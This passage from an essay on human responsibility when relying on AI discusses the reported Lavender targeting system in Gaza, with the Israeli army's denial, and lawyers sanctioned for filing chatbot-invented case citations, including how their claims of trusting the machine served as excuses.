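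The published findings cover equipment, procedures and training, but not how the operators saw their own responsibility, so they cannot show whether any operator was morally complacent. The people who wrote the training and sent a battery into the field without its communications equipment had far more than a minute to make their decisions.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had approved its widespread use after checking a sample of several hundred of the people it had marked and finding it right about 90% of the time.

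The officers could have examined the intelligence behind each name, but said they were not required to. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described his role as no more than a "stamp of approval". Officers also spoke of pressure to produce more targets. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 whom the system had misidentified.

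Israel's army disputed this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Jovchevski and colleagues disagree with writers who call the reported approvals automation bias, because they do not apply the term to errors caused by an impossible workload. If analysts had no time to verify a target, or to act on what they found, we cannot tell from their errors how much they trusted Lavender. The deaths that followed would result from wrongful use, or even malicious misuse, of the system. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because it would treat a decision about how to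 fight a war as a mental weakness of junior staff.

A commander who allows 20 seconds for a decision to kill has decided that nobody will check it, whatever the official procedure requires. That is a good reason to look first at the commander. It would be unfair to blame only the analyst, who could become a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for a policy set above him.

But the argument depends on disputed facts. If the army did require an independent examination and allowed enough time for it, analysts who approved targets in seconds were breaking the rules and were much more likely to have been negligent or complacent. Israel's denial, if true, would therefore clear the army of one charge but make the analysts' reported conduct look worse. It is also unclear whether the army imposed a 20-second limit. Analysts may have settled on 20 seconds themselves because they saw little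 point in taking longer.

Lack of time is also only a partial excuse. Analysts who could not investigate each name could still know that they were approving names without investigating them. An analyst who complained to his superiors or refused to approve names he had not examined would still have treated the decision as partly his.

One of Abraham's sources said that officers had lost people they knew in the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Elke Schwarz quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who warned in the 1950s that computers would take over decisions while the human stands aside, "washing his hands of the burden". Schwarz argues that people who feel inferior to their machines are more inclined to look to them for authority and absolution.

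The officer's remark fits the claim about relief, but it does not show that he thought the machine was responsible. He may have meant that it spared him from acting in anger. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval was, if anything, unusually clear about what he had and had not done. People who talk to journalists about such work may also be the ones it troubled most.

### Reliance on a machine as an excuse

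Case reports can show how a failure happened in detail that no experiment would have uncovered. In one case, a partner added citations from a chatbot, a junior lawyer read them for typing errors, and their supervisor approved the result within about fifteen minutes. But such reports begin with a failure that somebody noticed, so Charlotin's database leaves out lawyers who check everything or who check nothing but are lucky.

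They are also poor evidence that AI caused the failure. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which a US appeals court decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two non-existent cases that he said he had copied from another brief. He may never have used a chatbot, but he did much the same thing as Reeves. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) recounts that the judges said they were concerned about trained lawyers who fail to check, whatever AI's future in litigation. They also criticised the opposing lawyers for not noticing the false citations.

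People who have trusted a machine may also exaggerate that trust to escape blame. An honest mistake usually brings a lighter penalty than a lie, so a lawyer gains by claiming that he believed the chatbot. In May 2023 Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", and attached screenshots in which he asked whether *Varghese* was real and it answered that it was. The screenshots suggested that he had tried to check the case and been misled. Two weeks later he changed his account and said he had asked the question only after he already suspected that the case was invented. Castel took the change as a reason to doubt him.

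Schwartz also claimed at first that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but under questioning he agreed that ChatGPT had been his research. Without the hearing, researchers might have cited his first affidavit as a clear case of overtrust.

The same problem could be more serious in a war crimes trial. Coco's analysis implies that an operator who honestly trusted a machine may have lacked the intent that a conviction requires. Prosecutors would have to disprove a state of mind that only the operator could observe. Logs showing how long she looked at the evidence, and whether she had overruled the machine before, would then matter more than her testimony.

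Judges in civil cases need not decide what a lawyer believed, because the duty to check citations does not depend on it. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, filed three documents with false citations in one trademark case, the second in response to a court order about the first. In the original brief, 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), Feldman never checked the citations himself, though he said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. Judge Katherine Failla held that even if she believed his whole explanation, he had broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them.

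Feldman went further than Schwartz by leaving the checking to machines as well as the drafting. This might suggest moral complacency, but his testimony does not help to establish it. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that he sometimes claimed full responsibility while playing down what he had done and offering unlikely explanations. The heaviest consequence fell on his client, a company that had presumably trusted him to read his own brief. Failla entered judgment against it without a trial, while Feldman had to pay almost $39,000 in costs in October 2026.

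Accepting blame can be as strategic as denying it. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* first denied using AI, then apologised, and the judges only admonished him, partly because they found him contrite. The ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings* reports that Butler Snow told the Alabama court there were "no excuses for counsel’s behavior, only explanations". That may have been sincere, but it was also a sensible thing to tell an angry judge. Other lawyers admit to as little as possible. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients there for two years. She acknowledged using AI but called her mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors", according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

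People's actions before anyone accused them are better evidence of how they regarded a decision than what they said or did afterwards. LoDuca forwarded, without reading it, a document that challenged his sworn statement, when he had nobody to impress. Taylor, by contrast, objected to Robodebt while it was still government policy and she had nothing to gain by objecting.
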